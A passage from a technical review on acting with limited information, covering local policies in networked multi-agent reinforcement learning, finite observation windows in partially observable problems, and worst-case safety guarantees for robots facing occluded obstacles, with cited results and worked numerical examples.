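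In one example, two agents each choose a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing otherwise. If each currently chooses a with a probability below one third, each does better by choosing b more often, and learning leads both to choose b all the time. Neither can then gain by changing alone, although changing together would double the reward. Both agents can already see everything, so letting them see more would not help.

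In the other example, a machine has three states in a row, L, M and R, and the agent can't see which one it is in. The machine earns 1 per step in L or R and nothing in M. At each step the agent pushes left or right, which moves the machine one state in that direction unless it is already at that end. If the agent pushes each way half the time, the machine earns 2/3 per step on average. The benefit of pushing left in L exactly cancels the harm in R, so the agent gets no signal to change. Pushing left only a quarter of the time would raise the average to 10/13.

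If the agent always pushed right, the machine would end up in R and stay there, and the agent would earn 1 at every step, as much as if it could see the state. The value loss of this window is therefore zero, and only the learning method fails. Choosing each action half the time, at random, is the worst policy in the example, and any slight departure from it would give the agent a signal to improve. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that learners usually get stuck.

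Giving each agent a larger neighbourhood to learn from can also make learning harder. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers for networks of machines that could break down and affect their neighbours, and varied both the size of the neighbourhood and how many numbers each agent could use to summarise it. With 16 numbers on a line of machines, agents whose neighbourhood extended one link earned 0.676 per machine, while those whose neighbourhood extended three links earned 0.392. With 32 numbers, both earned about 0.676. Agents that used a full table of values did worse than those with the best summaries after the same amount of training, presumably because most of the table's entries had received too little data.

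### How close a local policy comes to the best one

A bound on value estimates doesn't show that agents can act well from a window, because it holds for a given set of policies, while the value loss concerns the best ones. The step-counting argument doesn't show this either. An agent that chooses its action by looking κ links away can respond at once to a distant change and pass the effect on to its neighbours, so influence can travel κ links in a single step.

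Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first limit on this loss for networks of this kind. They considered policies in which each agent's response to the others fades with distance. Under certain conditions, improving such a policy produces another policy of the same kind, so repeated improvement leads to an optimal policy that also has this property. Each agent can then replace everything beyond κ links with default values, and the loss satisfies:

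loss ≤ r̄(4 − 3γ)/((1 − γ)(4 − 5γ)) × 1/(κ + 1)^b

The loss shrinks more slowly than the error in the value estimates. The exponent b is larger when nodes affect one another less. With r̄ = 1 and γ = 0.5, keeping the loss to at most 0.1 requires κ = 33 when b = 1 and κ = 5 when b = 2.

The theorem has three conditions. The discount factor must be below 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues think is only a limitation of their proof. The total influence on each node's next state, including the influence of its own state and action, must be less than one half. This rules out, for example, a robot whose move fully determines which cell it enters next. Finally, the objective must include a bonus for acting randomly (entropy regularisation) that outweighs the ordinary rewards. The bonus researchers often add to keep agents exploring is small by comparison.

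The size of this bonus greatly narrows what the theorem covers. With the numbers above and two actions per agent, b = 1 requires a weight on randomness of about 217 times the largest reward. The proof then implies that the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability between 49.8% and 50.2%. An agent that acts almost at random has little use for information, whether nearby or distant. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a local window suffices when agents need to respond decisively to what they see. Zhang and colleagues' method also performed well in simulations outside these conditions, but they believe that the limits on influence and randomness would be hard to remove from the proof.

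Stronger results hold for linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present states and control inputs plus random noise, and the penalty to be minimized grows with the squares of the states and inputs. Engineers use such models for power grids and transport networks. Yan and Shen proved in *Distributed Policy Gradient for Linear Quadratic Networked Control with Limited Communication Range* (2024) that local controllers can learn to perform almost as well as a central controller that sees the whole system. The gap shrinks exponentially as the local controllers communicate over longer distances while learning and act on information from farther away.

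Their result holds only if the interactions are weak enough or the network has few enough links. The best central control in such a system is a weighted sum of the states. Earlier research that Yan and Shen described found that these weights fade almost exponentially with distance if the direct interactions do. Wider communication also helps keep the system stable while the controllers learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own bound shrinks more slowly because choosing among separate actions is harder than adjusting a linear control, but they leave the question open.

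### When influence does not fade

The general bound relies on discounting. Many systems have no natural discount factor, because what matters is their long-run average performance, such as the number of messages a communication network carries per hour. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that influence need not fade with distance in this case. A network of simple nodes can represent hard problems such as graph colouring, where the task is to colour every node so that linked nodes differ, and the colour of one node can restrict the choices for nodes far away.

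Influence does fade if each node passes on only part of what it receives. To check this, a designer finds the most that each neighbour, and the node itself, can change the probabilities of the node's next state, and adds these amounts together. If the total is at most ρ for every node, and ρ is less than 1, then:

difference in value ≤ r̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − ρ)

Value here means the total amount by which an agent's rewards exceed or fall short of their long-run average. The formula is the general bound with ρ in place of γ. For an error of 0.1, ρ = 0.9 again requires κ = 43, while ρ = 0.5 requires only κ = 4.

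Suppose a node can change its own probabilities by up to 0.4, and each of four neighbours can change them by up to 0.1. The total is 0.8, and κ = 17 is enough. With eight such neighbours, the total is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer applies, even though no single link is stronger. In the average-reward paper, Qu and colleagues report that influence usually faded in networks they generated at random. Designed systems may behave differently, for example if each machine on a production line can work only when the one before it does.

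In all these results, distance is the number of links, not metres. If a central dispatcher can change the lights at every junction in a city, any two junctions are at most two links apart, and a window of two links contains the whole city. If the designer leaves the dispatcher out of the map, the bound will appear to justify a small window but won't be valid. Liang and colleagues cite work that extends the theory to networks with random and non-local links, but the basic model doesn't cover them.

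More recent results still depend on these conditions. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that only direct neighbours affect a node's next state and that the total influence on each node is less than 1. They call relaxing this an important direction for future work. They also prove that agents can learn the best local policies if the objective includes a strong enough bonus for randomness, but these policies may not be best for the objective without the bonus.

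### Limits on any local rule

Some network problems involve a single decision instead of a series of steps. For example, a fleet of vehicles may need to divide up tasks at the lowest total cost when each vehicle can reach only some of them. In *On Local Computation for Optimization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Brown, Rossi and colleagues (2020) let each agent solve a smaller version of such a problem, containing only the variables within k links of the agent and the constraints that involve only those variables. They proved that the error in the agent's own part of the solution is at most Cλ^k, where C is a constant for the problem and λ is below 1. Researchers call this weakening of influence with distance correlation decay or spatial decay.

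The value of λ depends on the problem's condition number, which is higher when the solution is more sensitive to small changes in some directions than in others. If the condition number is 4, then λ is 1/3, and five extra links reduce the error bound by a factor of at least 100. The same reduction takes 23 links for a condition number of 100, and 231 links for 10,000. The proof requires smooth, bowl-shaped cost functions, which give the problem a single best solution that shifts gradually as conditions change. The agents' separate solutions may not satisfy every constraint exactly, so part of a task might remain undone.

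A yes-or-no choice can depend on distant parts of a network. Suppose a row of 101 junctions is joined by corridors, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or the other. The minimum is 50 guards, and the only way to achieve it is to put them at the even-numbered junctions. For a junction near the middle, a view of ten links in each direction doesn't show whether its number is even or odd. Moving a junction from one end of the row to the other leaves that view unchanged but reverses whether the middle junction should have a guard. Any rule that uses only this view must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

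Making the choice at the junction would require information from at least as far away as one end of the row, however long the row was. Each choice completely determines the next, so the end affects distant junctions as much as near ones. An approximate answer is much easier to find locally, since putting a guard at every junction would cover all the corridors with about twice as many guards as necessary.

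On some networks, local rules can't find even approximate answers. This guarding task is an example of the minimum vertex cover problem. Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer studied it along with the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of nodes with no links between them. They proved lower bounds on the error of any rule that lets each node decide from its k-hop neighbourhood. Brown and colleagues describe this work as a study of how the error bounds change as the neighbourhood grows. Because the lower bounds apply to every such rule, an algorithm can only do better than them by using a larger neighbourhood.

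## Proofs about how much of the past is needed

A robot enters a T-shaped maze. A sign at the entrance points toward the arm that holds the goal, which is left or right with probability 1/2 each. The robot then moves down a corridor of ten identical cells to a junction, where it has to turn. It earns 1 if it turns toward the goal and 0 otherwise.

A robot that remembers the sign earns 1 every time. If its memory is a window of recent observations, the window must hold 12 of them: the sign, the ten cells and the junction. With a window of 11, the robot remembers the same things at the junction whichever way the sign pointed, so it can only guess. Its value loss is 1/2, the same as with a window of one. If the corridor had 1,000 cells, the window would have to hold 1,002 observations. The sign matters just as much at the end of a long corridor as at the end of a short one, whereas in many networks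 influence weakens with distance.

The example assumes that the robot can move down the corridor in only one way. If it could walk along either wall and remember its last move, it could keep to the left wall after a left sign and the right wall after a right one. At the junction, its last move would then show which sign it had seen, so a window of two steps would be enough.

### Policies that use only the latest observation

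The shortest window holds only the latest observation, and a policy that uses nothing else is called memoryless. Such policies can be arbitrarily poor. Suppose the robot must pass through ten mazes in a row, each with its own sign, and earns a reward of 1 only if all ten turns are correct. A robot that remembers the signs always earns the reward, while a memoryless one earns it in one run out of 1,024. Each additional maze halves the memoryless robot's chances.

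Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard because places that look alike have to share an action. When the agent sees the full state, a planner can improve the action in each state separately. But a shared action may help in one place and do harm in another, so the planner may have to compare whole policies. With 20 possible observations and four actions, there are 4^20 memoryless policies, or about a trillion.

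Policies that use the whole history have the opposite problem, since they can be too large to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length. Golowich and colleagues extended this result to approximately optimal policies. A window of moderate length avoids both problems but works well only in environments where the distant past stops mattering.

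### How beliefs forget where they started

Suppose two robots each estimate the probability that a door is open. One has the full history and estimates 0.999. The other has forgotten most of the history and estimates 0.9. Both then read the same sensor, which is correct 90% of the time.

If the sensor reads "open", their probabilities rise to 0.9999 and 0.988, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.099 to 0.012. If it reads "closed", they fall to 0.991 and 0.5, and the difference grows to 0.49. The better-informed robot expects "closed" about one time in ten, so on average the difference shrinks to 0.06. Engineers call the rule that updates the belief a "filter", and filter stability means that beliefs started from different guesses converge in this way as the same observations arrive.

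If the filter is stable, an agent with a long enough window can choose almost as well as an agent with the full history. An agent with a window of m steps can start from a fixed guess about the state m steps ago, for example that all states were equally likely, and update it with the observations and actions in the window. An agent with the full history makes the same updates but starts from the correct belief about that moment. When the filter is stable and m is large enough, the two agents end up with nearly the same belief, so each action has nearly the same expected reward for both.

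This never happens in the maze. The robot that remembers the sign is certain which arm holds the goal, while the robot that has forgotten it gives each arm a probability of 1/2, and nothing either robot observes in the corridor brings their beliefs closer together.

### Dynamics that erase and observations that reveal

Two changes to the maze would make a short window work. One is to let the past become irrelevant. Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that someone moves the goal to an arm chosen at random. After m steps, the sign is right with probability 1/2 + 0.95^m/2, so a robot that has forgotten it loses 0.95^m/2. The loss is 0.30 after 10 steps, 0.04 after 50 and 0.003 after 100. The robot with the window does no better than before, and the loss shrinks only because remembering the sign is worth less.

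The other change lets the robot recover the information from recent observations. Suppose the goal stays put, but each cell has a faint arrow that the robot reads correctly three times in four. If the robot follows the majority of the last nine arrows, it turns the wrong way 4.9% of the time, and with 21 arrows this falls to 0.6%. The robot no longer needs to remember the sign, even though the information on it matters as much as before.

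An exact test covers both cases for systems that have finitely many states and no agent acting on them. Golowich and colleagues report that the belief eventually forgets its starting point if and only if any two starting beliefs that predict the same observations lead to the same long-run probabilities for the state. For the belief to forget, any difference in the starting belief must either show up in the observations or die out by itself. The test gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to work out how long the window has to be.

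Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, gave such a rate for agents that act. Under their conditions, the loss from using only the last m steps shrinks exponentially as m grows:

loss ≤ K(αγ)^m, where α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q)

K is a constant for the problem and γ is the discount factor. The two δ terms measure overlap. The overlap between two lists of probabilities is the sum of the smaller number in each position. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if no outcome has positive probability in both. δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states under the same action, and δ_Q is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities of any two states.

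Kara and Yüksel tested the theory on a machine that may break down and is monitored by an unreliable sensor. If a working machine breaks with probability 0.3, a repair succeeds with probability 0.3 and the sensor is wrong 30% of the time, then δ_T is 0.3, δ_Q is 0.6 and α is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. This is only just below 1, the limit the result requires. The result also requires a small discount factor, below 0.2 if the designer relies on the paper's general estimates. A reward two steps ahead would then carry less than 4% of the weight of an immediate one.

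In the formula, dynamics that erase the past strengthen the guarantee, but a more informative sensor weakens it, because a smaller δ_Q makes α larger. This happens because the proof allows for readings that push beliefs apart, as "closed" did for the two robots. The tests showed the opposite. With γ = 0.8 and a sensor that was wrong 30% of the time, the loss fell towards zero as the window grew to five steps. It fell faster in a second test where the sensor was wrong only 1% of the time, although repairs also succeeded slightly more often in that test. In both tests α was above 1, so the theorem gave no guarantee.

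### When every observation is informative

Golowich and colleagues took the opposite approach. They assume nothing about how the environment changes, only that each observation is informative. A belief about the state implies a prediction of the next observation, with a probability for each possible reading. Their observability condition requires that, for any two beliefs b and b′:

difference between the predictions from b and b′ ≥ ω × (difference between b and b′)

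Both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability, so they range from 0 to 2. The observability constant ω is between 0 and 1. Suppose a sensor reports the true state half the time and otherwise reports a state chosen at random. The random reports have the same distribution whatever the agent believes, so the predictions from two beliefs differ by half as much as the beliefs do, and ω is 1/2.

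The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states. The floor with 20 doors has about 420 million states, so a robot that reads only the two nearest doors can't satisfy the condition.

When the condition does hold, beliefs come together exponentially fast. Let S be the number of states. If one agent starts from the correct belief and another from the guess that all states are equally likely, then after t steps:

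expected gap between their beliefs ≤ (1 − ω^4)^t × S

The proof rests on two facts. A change in the environment can't widen the gap between the beliefs, because it affects both in the same way. An observation tends to narrow the gap, because different beliefs predict different readings and the actual reading usually favours the better one. Earlier researchers had used these facts to prove a slower rate, at which halving the gap requires doubling the window. That is too slow for planning, because small errors add up over a task and the window needed would be longer than the task itself. Golowich and colleagues also tracked how much the gap varies from one reading to the next, which gave them the exponential rate.

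The condition needs to compare beliefs, not just states. Suppose the environment is permanently of type A or type B, and a coin toss at each step puts it in version 1 or 2 of that type. The sensor reads 1 or 2 in state A1, 3 or 4 in A2, 1 or 3 in B1, and 2 or 4 in B2, with equal probability. Any two of these states differ in how often they give each reading. But an agent that doesn't know the coin tosses expects all four readings equally often under both types, so no number of readings will tell it which type it is in. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning remains hard if observations only have to distinguish pairs of states.

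### From 143 steps to 13

Suppose the sensor has ω = 1/2, the environment has 100 states, and the designer wants an expected gap of at most 0.01. Each step multiplies the bound by 15/16, so it falls from 100 to below 0.01 after 143 steps. The table shows how the number of steps changes for a sensor that reports the true state with probability ω and a random state otherwise.

| ω | Steps until the bound falls to 0.01 |
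|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.25 | 2,354 |
| 0.1 | 92,099 |

These figures are guarantees for the worst environment the condition allows, and most environments need far less history. For example, suppose the state never changes and the agent with the full history already knows it. With the same sensor and 100 states, a direct calculation shows that 13 readings bring the expected gap below 0.01. An environment that erases its own past could need even fewer.

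The formula is also a simplified version of the theorem. The full proof replaces ω^4 with ω^4/2^40 and multiplies the bound by 4, which raises the requirement from 143 steps to about 190 trillion. Such large constants are common in proofs meant to establish how fast something shrinks, but they are impractical for choosing a window.

However, poor sensors require long windows in some environments. Golowich and colleagues give an example of a two-state environment whose state never changes, where the necessary window grows at least in proportion to 1/ω². A second version of their theorem matches this dependence on ω, but its window grows faster as the permitted gap shrinks.

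A small gap in belief also doesn't guarantee an equally small loss. If the expected gap is at most g at every step of a task with H steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their proof limits the loss to 2gH². With g = 0.01 and ten steps, the limit is 2, out of a possible total of 9. For a task of 1,000 steps, keeping this limit to about 1% of the possible total requires a gap of 0.000005, and the simplified formula gives a window of 261 steps. With the same 1% target, a task of 10,000 steps needs a window of 297. The window grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a short memory can be enough for a very long task.

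### How long planning takes

To find a good policy, Golowich and colleagues' method lists every possible window of recent observations and actions, works out the belief that each one implies, and plans backwards from the end of the task. With O possible observations, A actions and a permitted loss e, it takes time of the order of:

H × (OA)^(C · log(SH/e)/ω^4)

where C is a constant. This time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem but much more slowly than an exponential. Planning over full histories would take time of the order of (OA)^H.

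They also proved that no method can do much better, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This widely held conjecture states that, in the worst case, finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause of a formula takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The proof turns such a puzzle into a planning problem with many trials. In each trial the environment secretly picks a clause, and the agent sets the variables a few at a time, trying to satisfy that clause. At each step the sensor reveals the clause with probability ω. An agent that learns the clause early can easily satisfy it. But in some trials the sensor reveals nothing, and then the only safe choice is a set of values that satisfies every clause. With enough trials, the best policy succeeds every time if the puzzle has a solution and at most half the time if it doesn't. A fast planner could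 therefore be used to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

The lower limit on planning time and the method's planning time are both quasipolynomial, but the exponent grows with 1/ω in the lower limit and with 1/ω^4 in the method.

### The price of a longer window

Ten possible observations and four actions give about 100 million histories of five steps and 4 billion of six. For the environment with 100 states, the observability condition requires at least 100 possible observations. With four actions, a window of 143 steps has about 10^372 possible histories, far too many to list.

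Kara and Yüksel point out that their bound depends on the average error over the histories that actually occur, so a designer can plan for fewer histories by dropping very unlikely ones. A window is also a wasteful way to remember a single fact. In the maze, one bit recording the sign can replace a 12-step window, and it only doubles the number of situations to plan for. But the designer has to know in advance that the sign is worth recording.

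An agent that must learn from experience also needs more data for a longer window. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* studies an agent that acts at random for a while, counts how often each window follows each other window, and plans with the resulting model. For a fixed window, halving the permitted estimation error takes about four times as much data, the same rate as for an agent that sees the full state. Under earlier guarantees for learning from windows, halving the error took about 16 times as much data. The data requirement grows exponentially with the length of the window. If the agent has A actions and every observation has probability at least b in every state, each extra step multiplies the requirement by about (A/b)².

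The paper's simulation has three actions and b = 0.025, so each extra step multiplies the amount of data guaranteed to be enough by about 14,400. The guarantee on the window is just as conservative. It limits the loss from forgetting to 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1)/(1 − γ)², where ρ is 0.0025 in this simulation. With γ = 0.9, this limit is larger than any possible loss until the window reaches about 1,200 steps. In the simulation, the agent did better with each extra step as the window grew from one to five, and at each length it learned policies close to the best for that length.

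### Newer bounds and the maze

In *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024) removed the limit on the discount factor γ. They proved that, under either of two sets of conditions, the loss shrinks exponentially with window length for every γ below 1, so a window proportional to log(1/e) keeps the loss within e.

One set of conditions concerns the average gap between beliefs, measured in a way that accounts for the distance between states. If two beliefs place a robot one centimetre apart, this measure counts them as nearly the same, whereas the earlier one counts them as completely different. The other set limits the gap for every possible sequence of observations. It requires every observation to be possible in every state, and any two states to have broadly similar chances of leading to each next state.

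Both sets still rely on dynamics that erase the past. In one of their examples, with four states and a sensor that is wrong with probability q, each extra step multiplies the bound by 1 − q. Reducing the bound by a factor of 1,000 takes 20 steps if the sensor is wrong 30% of the time and 688 steps if it is wrong 1% of the time. The bound doesn't account for the information a good sensor provides, so it doesn't follow that better sensors need longer windows.

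The maze breaks the conditions of all these results. Consider two states in the middle of the corridor that differ only in which arm holds the goal. They look identical, so ω is 0 and Golowich and colleagues' bound never shrinks. They also never lead to the same next state, so δ_T is 0 and α is at least 1, which means Kara and Yüksel's theorem doesn't apply. Both sets of conditions in Demirci and colleagues fail for the same reason. The model-based learning result assumes that any state can follow any other in one step and that every observation is possible everywhere, and neither is true in the maze. According to the paper, guarantees for windows seem hopeless without some kind of forgetting, because important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

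A window can still work when these conditions are broken, as the machine-repair tests showed. Meeting them may not help much. For example, if the goal had a 0.1% chance per step of moving to a randomly chosen arm, the past would eventually stop mattering, but a robot that had forgotten a sign from 1,000 steps ago would still lose 0.18. A standing rule given once at the start of a task is like the sign in the maze, and an agent can lose it when someone trims its history.

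## Guarantees for robots that must assume something is hidden

The bounds in the last two sections limit losses in average reward. Engineers who design robots to move among people often want a worst-case guarantee instead. They assume that someone is behind a blind corner, rather than estimating how likely that is, and work out what the robot can still do.

### Stopping inside the space already seen

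A robot with limited sight can avoid every stationary obstacle if it can always stop within space it has seen to be free. Suppose it moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers a distance vt before the brakes act. Stopping then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). If the robot can see a distance R ahead, it is safe as long as:

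vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

With R = 30 m, t = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s², the limit is 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. At that speed the robot covers 7.5 metres while reacting and 22.5 while braking.

A pedestrian just out of sight may also be walking towards the robot at speed u. The pedestrian covers u(t + v/a) before the robot stops, so the condition becomes:

vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a) ≤ R

For a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s, the limit falls to about 13.1 m/s. The table gives the limits in m/s for other distances, assuming the same brakes and reaction time.

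| Distance the robot can see | Nothing hidden moves | Hidden pedestrian at 2 m/s | Hidden cyclist at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10 m | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 30 m | 15.0 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| 60 m | 22.1 | 20.2 | 14.1 |

If the robot can see only 5 metres, the cyclist could reach it before it can react, so the robot must already be standing still. Seeing twice as far doesn't allow twice the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

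*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves more general versions of both conditions using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. These cover curved paths and allow for a robot that speeds up before it reacts. If the robot in the example might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its reaction time, its speed limit for stationary obstacles falls from 15 to 14.1 m/s.

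They also dealt with robots that see only part of their surroundings. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, a robot with a 30-degree camera view leaves the area it has seen after 5.2 metres, however far the camera reaches. It would have to stay below about 5.2 m/s.

### Inevitable collisions and passive safety

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave that name to the states a robot has to avoid because, once in one, it will eventually hit something whatever it does. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle heading for a large wall at 100 km/h from 2 metres away. Braking at 5 m/s², it would need 77 metres to stop. At low speeds, the inevitable collision states are nearly the same as the collisions themselves, but at high speeds there are many more of them.

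Avoiding these states altogether would require a path that stays free of collisions forever. A robot that knows only the top speed of a moving object can't prove that any path does. The area the object might have reached grows every second and eventually covers the whole floor, so even a parked robot might be hit.

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) therefore guarantees only passive safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. A state is passively safe if the robot has at least one way of braking that brings it to rest before anything could reach it. The robot only has to consider the edge of what it can see, since anything farther away must cross that edge first. It can also check just a few ways of braking, because missing one that would have worked only makes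 it more cautious than necessary.

A robot at rest is passively safe. From then on, it chooses only actions that lead to another passively safe state. At least one such action always exists, because the robot can continue the braking manoeuvre it checked at the previous step.

Bouraine and colleagues simulated a robot among 22 objects that moved at up to 15 m/s without reacting to it or to one another. The robot could see up to 80 metres and brake at 7 m/s². In every collision over several runs, it was at rest. A robot that never moves would also satisfy the guarantee, so they programmed theirs to prefer actions that kept it moving. They acknowledge that the robot plans only one step ahead and may have collisions that a longer plan would have avoided.

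Passive safety allows a robot to stop directly in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. Under a stricter standard, passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave others enough room to stop. If the pedestrian in the earlier example needs one second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², stopping takes another 3 metres, which lowers the robot's speed limit from 13.1 to 12.2 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues proved this version too, but it protects people only if they try to stop.

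### Filling hidden lanes with possible traffic

On a road, a planner can use the map to narrow down what might be hidden. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) find each place where a lane relevant to the car disappears from view. They put an imaginary vehicle there with a range of possible positions, directions and speeds, with speeds from zero to 10% above the speed limit. They then compute an area that contains everywhere this vehicle could reach. Checking that area covers all the possible vehicles, whereas testing a random selection could miss some.

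Every 0.1 seconds, the car looks for a plan with a short stretch of normal driving followed by an emergency manoeuvre. It uses the plan only if the whole plan stays clear of the computed areas. If the car finds no such plan, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check. The manoeuvre can't always be a simple stop, because a car stopped halfway across a junction may be in the way of traffic.

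Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in three simulated junctions based on real ones in Germany. In one, a car travelling at 9 m/s had to join a main road, but a container hid oncoming traffic until about 2 metres before the junction. A version that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw another car and braked too late. The version that allowed for hidden traffic slowed in advance and stopped to give way. On an empty road it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue.

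Gentler braking can make the car more cautious. From 9 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds, in which a hidden car on the main road could travel about 35 metres. Braking at 2 m/s² takes twice as long, so the planner must allow for twice that distance.

The car can save some of this time by remembering what it has seen. In another test, a passing vehicle hid part of a lane that had just been visible, and the planner treated that part as if the car had never seen it. If the car saw a stretch of the lane empty one second ago, and hidden vehicles travel at up to 12 m/s, only the first 12 metres of that stretch could now be occupied. Orzechowski and colleagues propose tracking hidden areas in this way, which would let the car go faster without weakening the guarantee.

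### A stopping plan at every step

In model predictive control, a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with new sensor readings. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to hidden pedestrians. The robot detects the edge of a hidden area from a sudden jump between neighbouring distance measurements. It assumes that a pedestrian could set off from anywhere along that edge, in any direction, at any speed up to a given limit. The robot must avoid every place the pedestrian could reach, and every plan must end with the robot at rest.

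Because every plan must end with the robot at rest, the robot never runs out of valid plans. Suppose it has a valid plan of ten steps. After carrying out the first, it can keep the other nine and add a step of standing still. The nine remaining steps are still valid because new readings can only rule out places where a hidden pedestrian might be at any given time. The added step is valid because the method, like passive safety, accepts a collision with a stationary robot. In normal use the robot rarely has to stop, because it usually finds a better plan first.

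Firoozi and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot, with a second robot approaching from behind a corner. With an ordinary controller, the robot cut the corner and the two collided. With OA-MPC, it took a wider turn and both reached their goals. In simulation, OA-MPC took an average of 0.037 seconds to plan, compared with 0.023 for the ordinary controller, and never took more than the 0.1 seconds available. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often either controller would fail.

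The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as planned, but real wheels slip and motors lag. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (2020), Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues compute in advance how far a robot might stray from any plan, and allow only plans for which that whole area is free of obstacles. They also work out how far the robot must see to always have either a new plan or time to stop. Their robots stayed safe among stationary obstacles in thousands of simulations and dozens of real runs at up to 1.5 m/s.

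### Planning as if the way were clear

The controllers that crashed in these tests were truncating, because they planned as if the space they couldn't see were empty. A robot that assumed all unseen space was blocked would find no route to any goal out of sight. *Look before you sweep* (Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2019) uses both assumptions. Its robot plans a complete route as if its map showed every obstacle, but it never moves into space it has not seen. If it sees an unexpected chair on the way, it adds the chair to the map and plans again.

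This can produce odd routes. In one example, a robot has to end up at the far end of a hallway, facing out, but the hallway is too narrow to turn around in. The robot must drive in camera first to look, back out, turn around and then reverse in.

To find such a route, the planner must track everything the robot has seen as well as where it is. An exact search solved an easy hallway in under 10 seconds but had found no route through the hard one after more than two hours. Goretkin and colleagues also developed faster methods, some of which give longer routes. All of these methods apply only to stationary obstacles, because a space that was empty a minute ago may not still be empty if people are walking around.

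### When the robot cannot proceed

In traffic, even a small gap in a car's view can make it impossible to guarantee safety. *Representing the Unknown* (Nolte, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) describes a car travelling at 10 m/s on a two-lane road, with a parked van hiding part of the pavement and another car coming the other way. A pedestrian might step out from behind the van, and the oncoming car might swerve. If the car allows for both, only 5 metres of road ahead are certain to be clear. Even braking very hard, at 9 m/s², it needs 5.6 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. With a reaction time of half a second, it would have had to approach at no more than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) to stop in time.

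Nolte and colleagues argue that if everyone drove this cautiously, stopped vehicles would block inner cities. Human drivers accept some risk, and traffic laws let them rely on others to behave reasonably. A planner that assumes others will obey the rules can drive faster, but its guarantee holds only if they do.

Crowds cause the same difficulty. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010) found that a robot that strictly avoids inevitable collision states has to stop and wait too often. They let the robot proceed if its estimated probability of a collision is low enough. This replaces the worst-case guarantee with a limit on the probability of failure, and the reliability of that limit depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

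Mitsch and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a robot that follows their strict safety rules can still reach its goal and cross an intersection.

### Top speeds, brakes and detection

A worst-case guarantee covers only the cases its designer allowed for. Suppose a robot is travelling at 13.1 m/s, the limit for hidden pedestrians, when a cyclist appears 30 metres away, approaching at 10 m/s. If the cyclist doesn't slow down, the robot will still be moving at 8.7 m/s when they collide. In simulations, Firoozi and colleagues assumed that hidden pedestrians moved at 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, less than half the walking speed in the van example. When they raised the assumed speed, the robot kept farther from corners.

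The guarantee depends just as much on the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking rate from 5 to 2.5 m/s², a robot that keeps to the original speed limit of 15 m/s will hit a stationary obstacle 30 metres away at 10.6 m/s. A designer can set the limit using the worst braking rate expected, but the robot will then be slower on dry floors too.

The proofs also assume that the robot detects whatever is in view, at least to within a known error. A robot can misjudge something in plain sight, as a self-driving test car did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested a trained detector in sample rooms where they knew the chairs' true positions. For each room, they found how much they had to enlarge the detector's estimated boxes to cover every chair from every viewpoint they sampled. They then chose a margin large enough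 to give an 85% chance of safety in a new room of the same kind.

The margin was 0.73 metres on each side. That would block many routes, but the robot can rule out part of each enlarged box as it sees the chair from other angles. In 30 real room layouts, a four-legged robot avoided collisions in 90% of its runs. With a margin of only 0.02 metres, based on average errors over viewpoints, it hit a chair in half of its runs. The average was misleading because the robot's route determines which views it gets, and a single bad view can cause a collision. The 85% figure applies only to rooms similar to the samples, and only if nothing moves.

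## Experiments with partial views in grids, robot teams and human planning

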